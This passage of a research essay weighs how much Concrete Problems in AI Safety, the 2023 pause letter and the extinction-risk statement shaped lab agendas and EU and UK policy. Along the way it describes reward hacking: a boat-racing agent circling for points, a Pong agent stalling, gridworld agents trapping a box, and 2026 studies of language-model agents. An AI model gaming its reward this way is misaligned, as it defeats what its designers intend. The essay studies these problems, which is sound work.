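The other two problems come from learning itself. Safe exploration means trying new things without causing a disaster, so the robot may experiment with ways of mopping but should never put a wet mop in an electrical socket. Robustness to distributional shift means handling situations unlike those in training. A robot that learned its job in a factory might use chemicals too harsh for an office and be quite confident that it was right.

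Hardly any of the problems were new, as people involved in the paper acknowledged. In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Google's announcement of the paper, Olah (2016) wrote that researchers had already thought "quite a bit" about most of them. Safe exploration, for example, had a sizeable literature. In an interview published as *Transcript* (Conn, 2016), Amodei explained that the existing work was scattered across fields that had little to do with one another, and that much of it predated the recent advances in neural networks. He wanted to review it in one place and say what should come next. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* therefore proposed experiments for each problem, and an investigator tracing the paper's influence can look for those experiments in later work.

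### The link Karnofsky added

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* came out on 21 June 2016. The next day, Karnofsky (2016) recommended it in a short note of the same title to anyone wondering whether the risks were tractable. On 24 June he added a link to it in the May post that had announced Open Philanthropy's new priority, directly below the claim that important technical problems were ready to be worked on.

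He dated the addition. Without the date, the post would seem to answer his biggest reservation, tractability, by relying on a paper that had not yet been published. The published paper fails the hoop test as a cause of the decision because it came out afterward.

Karnofsky probably heard much of the paper's argument from its authors in person before anyone published it. The original text of his post already mentioned systems that seize control of their own rewards, systems whose actions have unreasonably far-reaching effects, and large changes in a system's inputs. It also pointed to a series of blog posts by Christiano. Karnofsky said that conversations about open technical problems had helped persuade him that useful work was possible, and in his June note he described four of the paper's authors as "friends and technical advisors". They thanked him, Dewey and Beckstead for helpful discussions.

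The paper could still have guided later grants. Karnofsky recommended it as a sign of "what sorts of research we would be most excited to fund". But no record connects it to a particular grant, so the evidence that it did is weak. Grant money had also supported the paper itself, since the FLI programme that Musk and Open Philanthropy had funded the year before paid for part of Christiano's work on it.

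### OpenAI and the authors' own plans

Amodei moved from Google to OpenAI at about the time the paper appeared. He told Conn that August that it was "more kind of an agenda paper" and that he and his co-authors planned to follow it up with tests on real systems. When Wiblin (2017) interviewed him a year later for *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, OpenAI's safety team consisted of Amodei and Christiano, with a third person about to join. The people setting OpenAI's safety agenda had written the paper, so they already held the views in it.

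Amodei offered one project as progress on both reward hacking and oversight. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents without a hand-written reward. A person watches two clips of the agent's behaviour, each a second or two long, and picks the better one. A neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. The agent then trains to earn as much predicted reward as it can, which produces new clips for the person to compare. The model treats the chance that a person prefers clip A to clip B as

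P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / [exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)]

where r_A and r_B are the total rewards it predicts for the two clips. If the totals are 2 and 1, the chance is about 73%. Training adjusts the predictions until they fit the choices people actually made. With 900 comparisons, in less than an hour, the researchers taught a simulated hopping robot to do backflips.

The 2017 method looks very similar to a proposal in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which suggested training a model to predict rewards and using it to play Atari video games with only a few direct reward signals. The 2017 team also tested its method on Atari games. But Christiano and Amodei worked on both papers, and the idea was older than the first one. According to a footnote in the 2016 paper, this part drew heavily on an informal essay by a co-author, posted on Christiano's blog.

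The 2017 team credited other work for its method, writing that its algorithm "follows the same basic approach" as two papers by Riad Akrour and colleagues, from 2012 and 2014. The team cited *Concrete Problems* for the general worry about misaligned objectives, alongside Bostrom and Russell, and for the odd behaviour that can result when an agent maximises a reward that captures only part of the goal. In one such case, an agent playing Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and its rallies went on indefinitely.

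The second follow-up came more than three years after the paper. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, presented Safety Gym, a set of 18 simulated environments for testing whether agents can learn without doing damage. According to OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the release date was 21 November 2019. Each environment keeps the reward for the task separate from the cost of running into hazards. The agent looks for a policy π, a rule for choosing actions, that solves

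maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

Here J_r is the expected reward, J_c is the expected cost, and d is a limit that a person sets. The alternative is to combine everything into one score, but then the designer has to guess how many points the agent should lose for a collision. The agent learns to be reckless if the penalty is too small and may learn nothing if it is too large.

Safety Gym resembles the 2016 proposals in fairly specific ways. *Concrete Problems* had called for a broad suite of environments in which careless agents come to harm, and had warned that agents might memorise the dangers of a particular one. Safety Gym shuffles its layout at the start of every episode, which prevents that. Amodei, though, is again an author of both papers. His colleague Joshua Achiam had published a method for learning under constraints in 2017, and the underlying mathematics dates from the 1990s.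 Ray and colleagues cite *Concrete Problems* for its list of safety problems. They also cite it as the latest of five sources on the dangers of exploration, the earliest of which is from 2008.

*Concrete Problems* may have helped its authors win over their colleagues. Amodei told Wiblin that many people at OpenAI doubted that useful safety work was possible yet, and that he had been trying to change their minds with *Concrete Problems* and the preferences paper. Some were convinced, but others thought the work was ordinary machine learning and couldn't see its connection to far more capable systems. Even so, OpenAI's announcement on the day of publication, *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), mentions that some of the problems were already part of OpenAI Gym, its software for testing agents.

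The evidence that the paper changed OpenAI's agenda is weak. A textual match with a possible common cause would normally be rated "moderate", but here the earlier essay, the stated plan to follow up and the overlapping authors are clear evidence of a common cause. Amodei and Olah kept working together and later helped found Anthropic. A Future of Life Institute interview with Anthropic's founders lists *Concrete Problems* among the projects that members of the group had shared in earlier jobs.

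### DeepMind

DeepMind, Google's London-based AI laboratory, is a fairer test because none of the six people who wrote *Concrete Problems* worked there. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced a set of small worlds laid out as grids, each illustrating one of eight safety problems. The agent sees a reward, while the researchers also keep a hidden score that measures what they really want.

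In the side-effects world, a box blocks the agent's way to a goal worth 50 points, and each step costs one point. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses the worlds, gives the scores. An agent that pushes the box down into a corner, where it is permanently stuck, earns 45 points of visible reward, but the hidden score deducts 10, leaving 35. Pushing the box sideways takes two more steps and earns 43 on both measures. An agent that sees only the visible reward therefore has a two-point incentive to trap the box. Leike and colleagues tested two standard learning agents, which became good at collecting visible reward but did badly on the hidden score wherever it differed from the visible one.

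They engaged closely with *Concrete Problems*, crediting it with the side-effects problem, reusing its vase example and discussing three of its proposed remedies. One was to penalise an agent for making the world different from how it would have been had the agent done nothing. They pointed out that such an agent might achieve its goal and then undo the benefits to remove that difference.

The suite draws only slightly on the rest of the list. Four of its eight worlds cover problems from the 2016 paper, but Leike and colleagues traced safe exploration to a 2014 review and distributional shift to a 2009 work. For reward hacking, which they called "reward gaming", they cited a 2016 piece by Jack Clark and Amodei. Amodei described one such case to Wiblin, in which an AI playing a boat-racing game circled a lagoon collecting points and never finished the race. They left out scalable oversight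 because it was too hard to express as a grid. The first problem on their own list, making agents that neither resist nor seek interruption, came from a paper that DeepMind had helped to write before *Concrete Problems* appeared. If the 2016 list had set the laboratory's agenda, it would probably have had a larger place in the suite.

The best evidence comes from work on side effects. In *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain* (22 June 2016), Krakovna called *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* "a milestone in setting concrete research objectives". She singled out the challenge of defining what it means for an agent to have a low impact on its surroundings. The following year she co-authored the Gridworlds paper, and in 2018 she was lead author of another paper on side effects.

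But Krakovna, Laurent Orseau and Shane Legg, all Gridworlds authors, had commented on a draft of the 2016 paper. Legg, Jan Leike and Miljan Martic had also just worked with Christiano and Amodei on the preferences project, so ideas could easily have passed between the two laboratories without any publication. Stuart Armstrong in Oxford had been writing about low-impact agents since 2012. There is moderate evidence that *Concrete Problems* influenced DeepMind's work on side effects, probably by making it happen sooner, and weak evidence that it influenced the rest of DeepMind's safety research.

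### Citations and newcomers

Citation counts can't show whether *Concrete Problems* set the laboratories' research agendas. A citation shows that a researcher knew of the paper by the time they wrote up their results, which may be long after they chose the topic. Researchers also cite papers to define a term, to satisfy a reviewer, to disagree, or because they wrote the earlier work themselves. After 2016, almost anyone writing about AI accidents had a reason to mention *Concrete Problems* whether or not it had influenced them, so a citation is only weak evidence of influence. A researcher's statement that they switched topics after reading the paper would be stronger evidence.

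Newcomers are the readers most likely to have chosen their research because of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", since they had no earlier plans to carry out. OpenAI hoped the problems would "inspire more people to work on AI safety research". Amodei told Conn that since he had joined OpenAI, a number of people, some new to machine learning and some established, had said they wanted to work on these topics. He had an interest in the paper's success, and he did not say that it had prompted them. Its reception suggests that it could have. Oren Etzioni, a prominent critic of worries about long-term AI risk, told a reporter, "These are the right people asking the right questions." Amodei thought that vagueness had put such researchers off, and that they liked having problems they could sit down and write a paper about.

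*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) introduces AI safety through the 2016 paper's list of problems and its cleaning robot example, then turns to a newer set of four problems that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2022. This is good evidence that the paper is still used to teach newcomers. The evidence that it drew people into the field is weak, though a survey asking safety researchers what first interested them might well improve it.

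### Raji and Dobbe's criticism

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) compared three of the original paper's five problems with real failures and concluded that the list leaves out much of what goes wrong. These omissions matter more if laboratories did organise their work around the list.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* illustrates safe exploration with the Uber test car that killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Companies test on public roads partly to gather training data, which exposes other people to the risks of exploration. The operator was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could review operators' behavior but rarely did, and federal investigators blamed an "inadequate safety culture". In a fatal Tesla crash in Florida two years earlier, the driver could have overridden the system but had come to rely on it and did not intervene.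 Both cars had a safety mechanism that people failed to use, and a better exploration algorithm would not have changed that.

Their example for scalable oversight was a cancer-advice tool built on IBM's Watson, on which a Texas hospital spent $62 million over five years. Because privacy law restricted access to patient records, the tool relied on guidelines and journal articles. Regulators then approved a new drug based on results from 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors revised their lung-cancer guidelines, but four cases were too few to change the tool's recommendations.

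As an example of side effects, Raji and Dobbe discussed a privacy lawsuit against Netflix, which had released customer records for a contest to improve its recommendations. They argued that companies sometimes knowingly accept harm to others, whereas "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" assumes a well-meaning designer whose system misbehaves. They also included harm done in building AI, such as poorly paid data-labelling work.

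The Netflix example is the least convincing, because people chose to release those records and no AI system did anything unexpected. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also did not omit these matters. It named privacy, fairness and policy as separate subjects that deserved work, and said that methods for limiting side effects could not replace extensive testing. The car crashes are harder to answer, because a laboratory could solve all five problems on paper and still have managers who never look at the monitoring data.

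### Reward hacking ten years later

The examples in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) were mostly robots and game-playing programs. The paper predicted that reward hacking would become more common as agents grew more complex, and that similar problems would arise in kinds of AI it did not discuss. Researchers now study reward hacking in language models that act as agents. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests such models in text versions of DeepMind's grids. The prompts describe the layout, the model's identity and its possible moves, but not goals, rewards or safety. The paper cites *Concrete Problems*, among others, for the point that nobody can list every safe action in advance. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* adds office versions of the same dangers, including a database migration and a compliance review.

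Both studies use almost the same central idea as the 2016 framing, a gap between the reward a system receives and what its designer wanted. The term "reward hacking" has lasted too. DeepMind's researchers wrote of "reward gaming" in 2017, but the 2026 study of their grids has "reward hacking" in its title.

A lasting name is weak evidence about what laboratories chose to study. Developers have to deal with models that exploit flaws in their rewards, whatever the problem is called, because those models will otherwise do the job badly. The evidence that *Concrete Problems* set the laboratories' research agendas is weak overall. The records support a stronger claim only for DeepMind's work on side effects.

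## Did the 2023 pause letter change what laboratories or legislators did?

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), the nonprofit that had held the Puerto Rico conference, published a letter asking laboratories to pause some of their training. The letter's influence should be easier to check than that of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which gave laboratories a list of problems to work on, because a laboratory either halts its training or continues.

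*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute (FLI) dated 22 March 2023, called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4, its most powerful language model at the time, eight days earlier. The letter said the pause should be public and verifiable and include all the key developers, and that governments should impose it if the developers could not arrange it quickly. Laboratories and independent experts were to use the pause to write shared safety protocols, and outside experts would audit developers' compliance.

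FLI also wanted developers to help governments set up new AI regulators, track the most capable systems and large pools of computing power, and make companies liable for harm. It also called for watermarks on synthetic content and public funding for safety research. Many people wanted these measures in 2023, so only the six-month pause would be clear evidence of FLI's influence if it appeared in a later decision.

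Staff at the Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrote the letter after consulting the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, among others, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Most signatories first saw it when FLI asked them to sign. On 29 March, Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 names, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. By mid-April there were over 26,000, including some DeepMind researchers, according to The Next Web. Later totals differ. After the letter leaked before its planned release, pranksters added some false names.

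### Did any laboratory pause?

No major laboratory announced a pause. The nearest thing to one was a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who appeared by video at a Massachusetts Institute of Technology event on 13 April. When an interviewer asked him about the letter, Altman criticised it and said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Says There's No Chat GPT-5 to Worry About…Yet* reported.

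Altman's statement that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 in April 2023 is weak evidence that the letter had an effect. GPT-4 was only a month old, and GPT-3 had come out in 2020, so OpenAI would probably not have been training the next numbered model yet anyway. Suppose there was a 95% chance that OpenAI would not have been training GPT-5 that April without the letter. Even if the letter would have made this certain, Altman's statement raises the odds that the letter had an effect by only about 5%.

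Altman also had a technical reason to hold off. That same week, Meyer (2023) quoted him in Fortune as saying the era of ever-larger models was ending and OpenAI would improve its models "in other ways". He made no verifiable commitment. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023), Google was developing Gemini, so even a real halt at OpenAI would not have been the joint pause FLI wanted.

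The letter might still have made companies a little more cautious. Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry who signed it, thought it gave them "some cover" for caution and that they had slowed down. He admitted that nobody could know whether they would otherwise have gone faster. Reiner did not work at any of these companies, and his impression is weak evidence at best.

Musk signed the letter, but by 18 April Meyer's newsletter was covering TruthGPT, a rival chatbot that he said he would build, and his company xAI now competes with OpenAI. This shows that signing the letter did not commit anyone to a pause, even a signatory with the money to start a laboratory. Musk may still have signed in good faith, because someone can want every company to stop but be unwilling to stop alone.

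The grade for the claim that the letter made a laboratory pause is "none shown". Altman's remark is the only possible evidence, and no record suggests that OpenAI had planned to train GPT-5 that spring and then changed its plans.

### What the early signatories expected

*Why They're Worried*, a study by two MIT students (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), found that many of the letter's signatories would not have judged it a failure, though most people would. The students emailed the first hundred signatories whose addresses were public, along with nearly all the early signatories connected to MIT. They received 37 contributions from 143 emails and interviewed 21 people.

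Almost none of the 37 had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Some liked the idea but thought it unrealistic, and others did not think it was the right step. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Another signatory had not read the whole letter.

Some signatories hoped the letter would give developers an excuse to slow down in a race that no company could safely leave on its own. Others wanted to alert the public or get governments moving. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, told student interviewers that a thousand signatures would make no difference but regulators would. Many signatories were more worried about misinformation, lost jobs and the power of a few companies than about human extinction.

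If these answers are typical, the absence of a pause is weak evidence about whether the letter achieved what its signatories wanted. But the signatories did not write it, and FLI described its own aims in FAQs published on 31 March. Its "central hope" was a pause during which the competing companies would work out how to proceed more safely. It added that the proposal could help to "channel the political will" for slower reforms. Judged by these aims, the letter failed to achieve FLI's main one but could still achieve the second.

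The study is also weak evidence about signatories in general. Only about a quarter of those contacted contributed, and they may have been the ones with the most to say. FLI had approached many of the early signatories personally, and the students deliberately oversampled MIT. The students acknowledged the "unabashed sampling bias". The paper was coursework, and the interviewees approved how it represented them.

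The answers are also less reliable because the students collected them in the weeks after publication, when signatories could already see that the laboratories had not paused. Someone who had hoped for a pause in March might sincerely remember in May that they had never expected one. A survey on the day of signing would have been much better evidence.

### Twelve members of the European Parliament reply

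The best-documented response came from twelve members of the European Parliament who were negotiating its version of the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. On 17 April they published their own open letter, "A call to action on very powerful AI". Two of them, Dragoș Tudorache and Brando Benifei, were the rapporteurs who led Parliament's work on the bill. Eight were shadow rapporteurs, who follow a bill for their political groups, and the other two had led work on it in other committees. Their parties ranged from the Greens to the conservative right.

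The twelve wrote that they shared some of the concerns in FLI's letter but disagreed with its "more alarmist statements". They said they agreed with what they called its core message, the need for "significant political attention" to powerful AI. But FLI's main demand was that laboratories stop training more powerful systems, and the twelve did not repeat it.

Instead they promised to put rules "specifically tailored to foundation models" into the AI Act. A foundation model is a large model, such as GPT-4, that developers can adapt to many different tasks. The members also asked Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, and President Joe Biden to convene a global summit on governing very powerful AI. (Britain hosted the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park that November.)

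This is much better evidence than Altman's remark because the lawmakers themselves named FLI's letter in writing within four weeks of its date. Reuters' *EU lawmakers call for summit to control 'very powerful' AI* reported that they had met in response to it. The letter had clearly reached them, and it very probably gave them the occasion to publish their own letter.

The evidence that the letter gave the legislators the idea for the rules is much weaker. They wrote that the arrival of powerful AI and its rapid improvement over the past year had "prompted us to pause and reflect on our work". They said they were convinced that general-purpose systems needed extra rules before they mentioned FLI.

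The twelve lawmakers had also heard the same request from elsewhere. A group of AI researchers had just published a brief urging the EU to extend the AI Act to tools like ChatGPT, according to IOL's *AI experts urge E.U. to tighten the reins on tools like ChatGPT* (2023). SiliconANGLE's *European lawmakers call for tighter controls on powerful general-purpose AI* (2023) noted that the lawmakers' letter followed this brief. FLI's letter does not mention the AI Act, so the brief more closely matches what the twelve promised, although they cited only FLI.

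### Where the foundation-model rules came from

The history of the drafts is the best test of the letter's influence on the law. The Commission proposes EU laws, Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, each adopt a position, and the three then negotiate a final text.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act without rules for general-purpose AI |
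| November 2021 | Slovenia, then chairing the Council, drafts an article on general-purpose AI |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| December 2022 | The Council adopts a position that includes duties for general-purpose AI |
| 14 March 2023 | Parliament's rapporteurs propose their own duties; OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| 22 March 2023 | Date on FLI's pause letter |
| 17 April 2023 | Twelve members of Parliament promise rules for foundation models |
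| 27 April 2023 | Parliament's political groups reach a provisional deal |
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament adopts its position |

*A law for foundation models* (Zenner, 2023), by an aide to Axel Voss, one of the twelve signatories, explains that the gap in the Commission's proposal came from its design. The Commission had borrowed its approach from product safety law, which works well for products with one intended purpose, such as toasters. But a foundation model has countless purposes, many of which its developer never foresaw. Under the original draft, a small European company that turned an American model into a recruitment tool would have been fully responsible for flaws in the model that it could neither inspect nor fix, while the model's developer would have had no responsibility.

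Legislators could want to close that gap without accepting FLI's warnings about losing control of civilisation, but they were slow to do it. In February 2023 Corporate Europe Observatory complained in *The lobbying ghost in the machine* that Parliament and the Council had both postponed the question after heavy lobbying by technology companies. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI's lobbying efforts*, OpenAI had argued to European officials in 2022 that its general-purpose systems should not count as "high risk", the category with the strictest duties. The Council's position contained an article on such systems but left the Commission to adjust the requirements later.

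Parliament's rapporteurs presented proposals for regulating AI developers on 14 March 2023, before the pause letter was published, so the letter is an unlikely explanation for Parliament's shift between February and April. The proposals would make OpenAI submit GPT-4 to external audits of its performance, predictability, safety and interpretability, as Meyer (2023) reported the next day in *Regulators are coming for OpenAI—but slowly*. Developers would also have to document the risks they could not reduce and look for bias in their training data.

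The wording of Parliament's June text links it to the rapporteurs' March proposals, not to FLI. The rapporteurs defined general-purpose AI as a system "trained on broad data at scale", designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. Parliament used almost the same words in June to define a foundation model. Zenner traces the definition to Stanford University. The pause letter fails the hoop test as the origin of the rules because the rapporteurs had proposed the main duties, and most of the key definition, eight days before the date on the letter.

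The pause letter could still have made the rules stronger or hastened them. Zenner describes Article 28b, Parliament's main provision on foundation models, as a "first brainstorming" at the end of the negotiations, and politicians who write rules in a hurry may well respond to the news. The March proposals covered all general-purpose AI, but by late April negotiators had singled out foundation models for stricter duties, as the twelve MEPs had promised.

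The changes do not look like FLI's work, however. EURACTIV's *MEPs seal the deal on Artificial Intelligence Act*, a report on the provisional agreement of 27 April, said the stricter duties confirmed previous proposals. FLI had not asked for the only significant last-minute change the article reported in this part of the text, a requirement that developers design generative models to respect EU law and fundamental rights, including freedom of expression.

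Outside audits are a better test of the letter's influence, because FLI had asked for rigorous ones. Article 28b contained nine obligations for developers, including identifying and reducing foreseeable risks with the help of independent experts, testing models for qualities such as safety and cybersecurity, and writing detailed documentation. But in his account of the June text, Zenner still listed compulsory outside audits among the questions left for the final negotiations. On audits, Parliament seems to have asked for slightly less after the letter than its rapporteurs had proposed before it.

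The twelve members probably used the letter, which was famous and had thousands of signatures, to argue that their existing proposals were urgent. It may have reassured a hesitant group or made industry's objections harder to defend. The case would be much stronger if one of the negotiators testified that this happened.

### FLI's earlier lobbying

The Future of Life Institute had been working on the AI Act long before it published the pause letter. It pointed out the lack of rules for general-purpose AI in the public consultation of August 2021, and put the subject first in its recommendations of March 2022. Two months later, its *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) provided draft articles that legislators could copy into the bill. These would have required developers to assess foreseeable misuse of their systems, keep checking for new risks, and have an outside body assess each system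 before it went on sale.

These papers are more likely than the pause letter to have influenced the rules, because they came early enough, went to the right people and proposed specific legal text. FLI noted in the May 2022 paper that Voss had already suggested a version of its definition in a draft opinion for Parliament's legal affairs committee. So at least one of the twelve was working on the problem a year before the pause letter, possibly before he had read anything by FLI.

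Influences other than FLI's lobbying papers could also explain Parliament's position on general-purpose AI. The Dutch organisation ALLAI was also arguing that leaving out general-purpose AI would burden small businesses, and FLI cited its work. FLI's paper describes systems "trained on broad data", much like the definition that Parliament adopted, but the phrase comes from the research literature, so the similarity doesn't show who copied whom. An investigator would need the amendments that members tabled in 2022, and the correspondence behind them, to credit FLI.

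In *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, Uuk (2026), FLI's head of European policy, recounts how the rules developed from 2021 to 2023 but never mentions the pause letter. He mentions FLI's warning in the 2021 consultation and writes that ChatGPT made the problem "politically impossible to ignore". The omission isn't conclusive, because the article was short and had another purpose, but Uuk had good reason to include his employer's most famous publication if he thought it had mattered.

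*General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) also treats ChatGPT as the main influence. ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023, and its popularity surprised EU legislators. It alarmed both the people at FLI who wrote the letter and the members of Parliament who wrote the rules, and it would have alarmed the members even without FLI's involvement.

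The final law is even further from the letter. Governments including France, Germany, Italy and Spain challenged Parliament's position that autumn, and negotiators settled the matter in December after a session of about 36 hours. They dropped the separate category of foundation models. All providers of general-purpose models now have basic duties, which are lighter for most open-source models. Providers of the most capable models have stricter duties, including testing their models adversarially and reporting serious incidents. Musk's xAI, one of the companies affected, signed only the safety and security chapter of the EU's voluntary code for complying with these duties.

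The evidence that the pause letter changed the EU's foundation-model rules is weak. The letter reached the people negotiating the rules before they had finished, but the remaining evidence is circumstantial, and work on the rules had begun before the letter appeared.

### The Senate hears about a pause

Two days after the members of the European Parliament published their letter, a subcommittee of the US Senate Armed Services Committee held a hearing on AI. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, said he opposed a pause and asked whether America's competitors could be expected to pause too. The three witnesses whose answers Fox News reported all opposed a pause.

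FLI had asked for a verifiable pause, but Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, thought it would be "close to impossible" to broker one internationally. Shyam Sankar of the software company Palantir argued that a pause would give China an advantage and let it set the standard for the world. Josh Lospinoso, co-founder of the security company Shift5, expected adversaries to continue regardless, leaving America with less say over the ethics of AI.

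FLI responded to the point about China in its FAQs, arguing that six months was too short for other countries to catch up, since the pause would affect only the largest training runs. That may be right about a single six-month pause, but it does not answer Matheny, because a government that cannot verify a pause does not know whether its rivals are using the time to catch up.

Some participants in the hearing were open to restrictions. Joe Manchin, the Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, asked the witnesses for more detailed ideas on regulation. Matheny suggested licences for new models, tighter export controls and limits on open models that people might misuse. But he proposed these as an alternative to a pause, and there is no record that he took them from FLI's list. The witnesses also urged the Pentagon to adopt AI faster.

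The letter clearly helped get senators to discuss a pause, if only to reject it. It is less certain that the letter made them pay more attention to AI in general. Fox News reported that Washington had largely ignored the call for a pause, and even without the letter, the subcommittee had good reasons to hold a hearing on AI a month after GPT-4's release.

FLI also reported in its FAQs that UNESCO had used the letter to press governments to act faster on its AI ethics principles. In the same week, another organisation asked the US Federal Trade Commission to stop new releases of GPT models. FLI had an interest in presenting both as signs of the letter's influence. UNESCO was already promoting its principles, however, and the complaint was filed so soon after the letter that it may well have been in preparation beforehand.

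The letter's effect on public opinion is even harder to establish. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but they may already have agreed with it, and they are not a cross-section of the public. A poll showing support for a pause after the letter came out would not be enough either, because respondents might have been just as worried about AI the month before. Pollsters would need to have asked similar samples the same question shortly before and after publication. Even then, GPT-4 came out so close to the letter that it could account for much of any change.

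There is moderate evidence that the letter increased political attention to powerful AI. The twelve members of the European Parliament said publicly that they had read it and agreed the subject needed more attention, and the senators' discussion of a pause is hard to explain without it. But the members also had a draft law to promote, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 were already alarming politicians in Europe and the United States.

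## Did the 2023 extinction-risk statement change British and European policy?

Ten weeks after the pause letter, which made a request that laboratories could refuse, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement on 30 May 2023. The center is an American nonprofit funded mainly by Open Philanthropy. The 22-word statement says that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside "societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war", but it doesn't request any specific action.

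Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers among the statement's signatories. Three led major AI laboratories. They were Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, a co-author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also signed, but Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta and had shared the Turing Award with them for work on neural networks, did not. Staff at the Center for AI Safety confirmed every signatory by email or in person, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). This guarded against false names like those that had appeared on the pause letter.

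Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, kept the statement short on purpose. He told Roose that a "menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message, and that some industry leaders had until then admitted their worries only in private. In *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, Meyer (2023) suggested that the statement appealed to these leaders because it made their technology sound powerful and committed them to nothing. Altman had criticised the pause letter, but he could sign this one without slowing OpenAI down.

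The statement's influence is hard to trace because it contains no specific demands. A government could hold a summit, pass a law or merely express concern, and in each case claim to be treating extinction as a priority. Only the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war is distinctive enough to match to wording in policy documents.

The statement gave politicians news about who was worried. People who sell a product usually play down its dangers, so a warning from the laboratory heads was harder to dismiss than one from a campaign group. The warning was not entirely new, since Altman had told a US Senate subcommittee earlier that month that the risks were serious enough to need government intervention.

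### What Britain had done before 30 May

In March 2023 the British government mainly wanted to encourage the AI industry. Its white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), left AI to existing regulators and put off new legislation for fear of burdening businesses. The minister's foreword listed physical harm, damage to mental health and threats to national security among the risks. The white paper mentioned existential risk only in passing, as serious but improbable.

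In October the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, quoted the extinction statement in a speech, but much of the change since March had happened before the statement was published.

| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 March | The white paper puts off new AI laws |
| April | The government commits £100 million to a Foundation Model Taskforce; Ian Hogarth's essay on "God-like AI" appears |
| 18 May | Sunak promises "guardrails" for AI |
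| 24 May | Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
| 30 May | The Center for AI Safety publishes its statement |
| 7 June | Sunak announces a global summit on AI safety |
| 18 June | The government names Hogarth as chair of the taskforce |
| 26 October | Sunak quotes the statement and announces the AI Safety Institute |
| 1–2 November | Governments and companies meet at Bletchley Park |

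Sunak's promise of guardrails, reported in LBC's *'Guardrails' will be put in place to regulate growth of AI* (2023), concerned familiar dangers such as disinformation and lost jobs. BT, the telecoms company, had just announced up to 55,000 job cuts, partly because of AI. Six days after Sunak's promise, he and the three laboratory heads met on 24 May and discussed a wider range of risks, from disinformation "to existential threats", according to the joint statement published as the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023). They also agreed that the companies would work with the taskforce, and Sunak said Britain was well placed to lead international talks on AI safety.

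The published extinction statement was therefore not the origin of the taskforce, or the reason Sunak first took up existential risk.

Sunak may have heard about the extinction-risk statement before it was published. *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (TIME, 2025) cites two people with knowledge of the 24 May meeting, who said Sunak surprised his visitors by asking why they had signed a worrying declaration that compared AI to pandemics and nuclear war. The center did not publish the statement until the following week, but it had already shared the text with a few prominent experts, and the text had then spread through the laboratories. If Sunak had heard about it by then, it might have influenced even the words "existential threats" in the joint statement. But the two people were speaking well over a year later, and may simply have misremembered the following week's news as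 part of the meeting.

TIME also reports that Sunak invited the three men to a summit that Britain was already planning for November. If so, the published statement did not give him the idea. Anyone who cites the anonymous witnesses as evidence that the statement reached Sunak early then has to explain why the summit was being prepared before the statement was published.

### From the statement to the summit

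Sunak quickly shared the statement on Twitter and wrote, "The government is looking very carefully at this." STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI* also quotes his remarks to broadcasters. He said that people would be concerned by the reports and that he wanted to reassure them, and he pointed to a step he had already taken, his meeting with the laboratory heads the week before.

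The UK Government announced the summit eight days after the statement, on the morning of Sunak's meeting with President Biden in Washington. *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* mentions that dozens of experts had warned "last week" of a danger to humanity like that of pandemics or nuclear weapons. It also mentions Sunak's discussions with the other G7 leaders, the 50,000 people working in AI in Britain, the freedom to act quickly outside the European Union, and the American company Palantir's decision to base its European AI work in the UK. Sunak had diplomatic and commercial reasons to host the summit whatever he thought about extinction. Twelve members of the European Parliament had already called for a summit in April.

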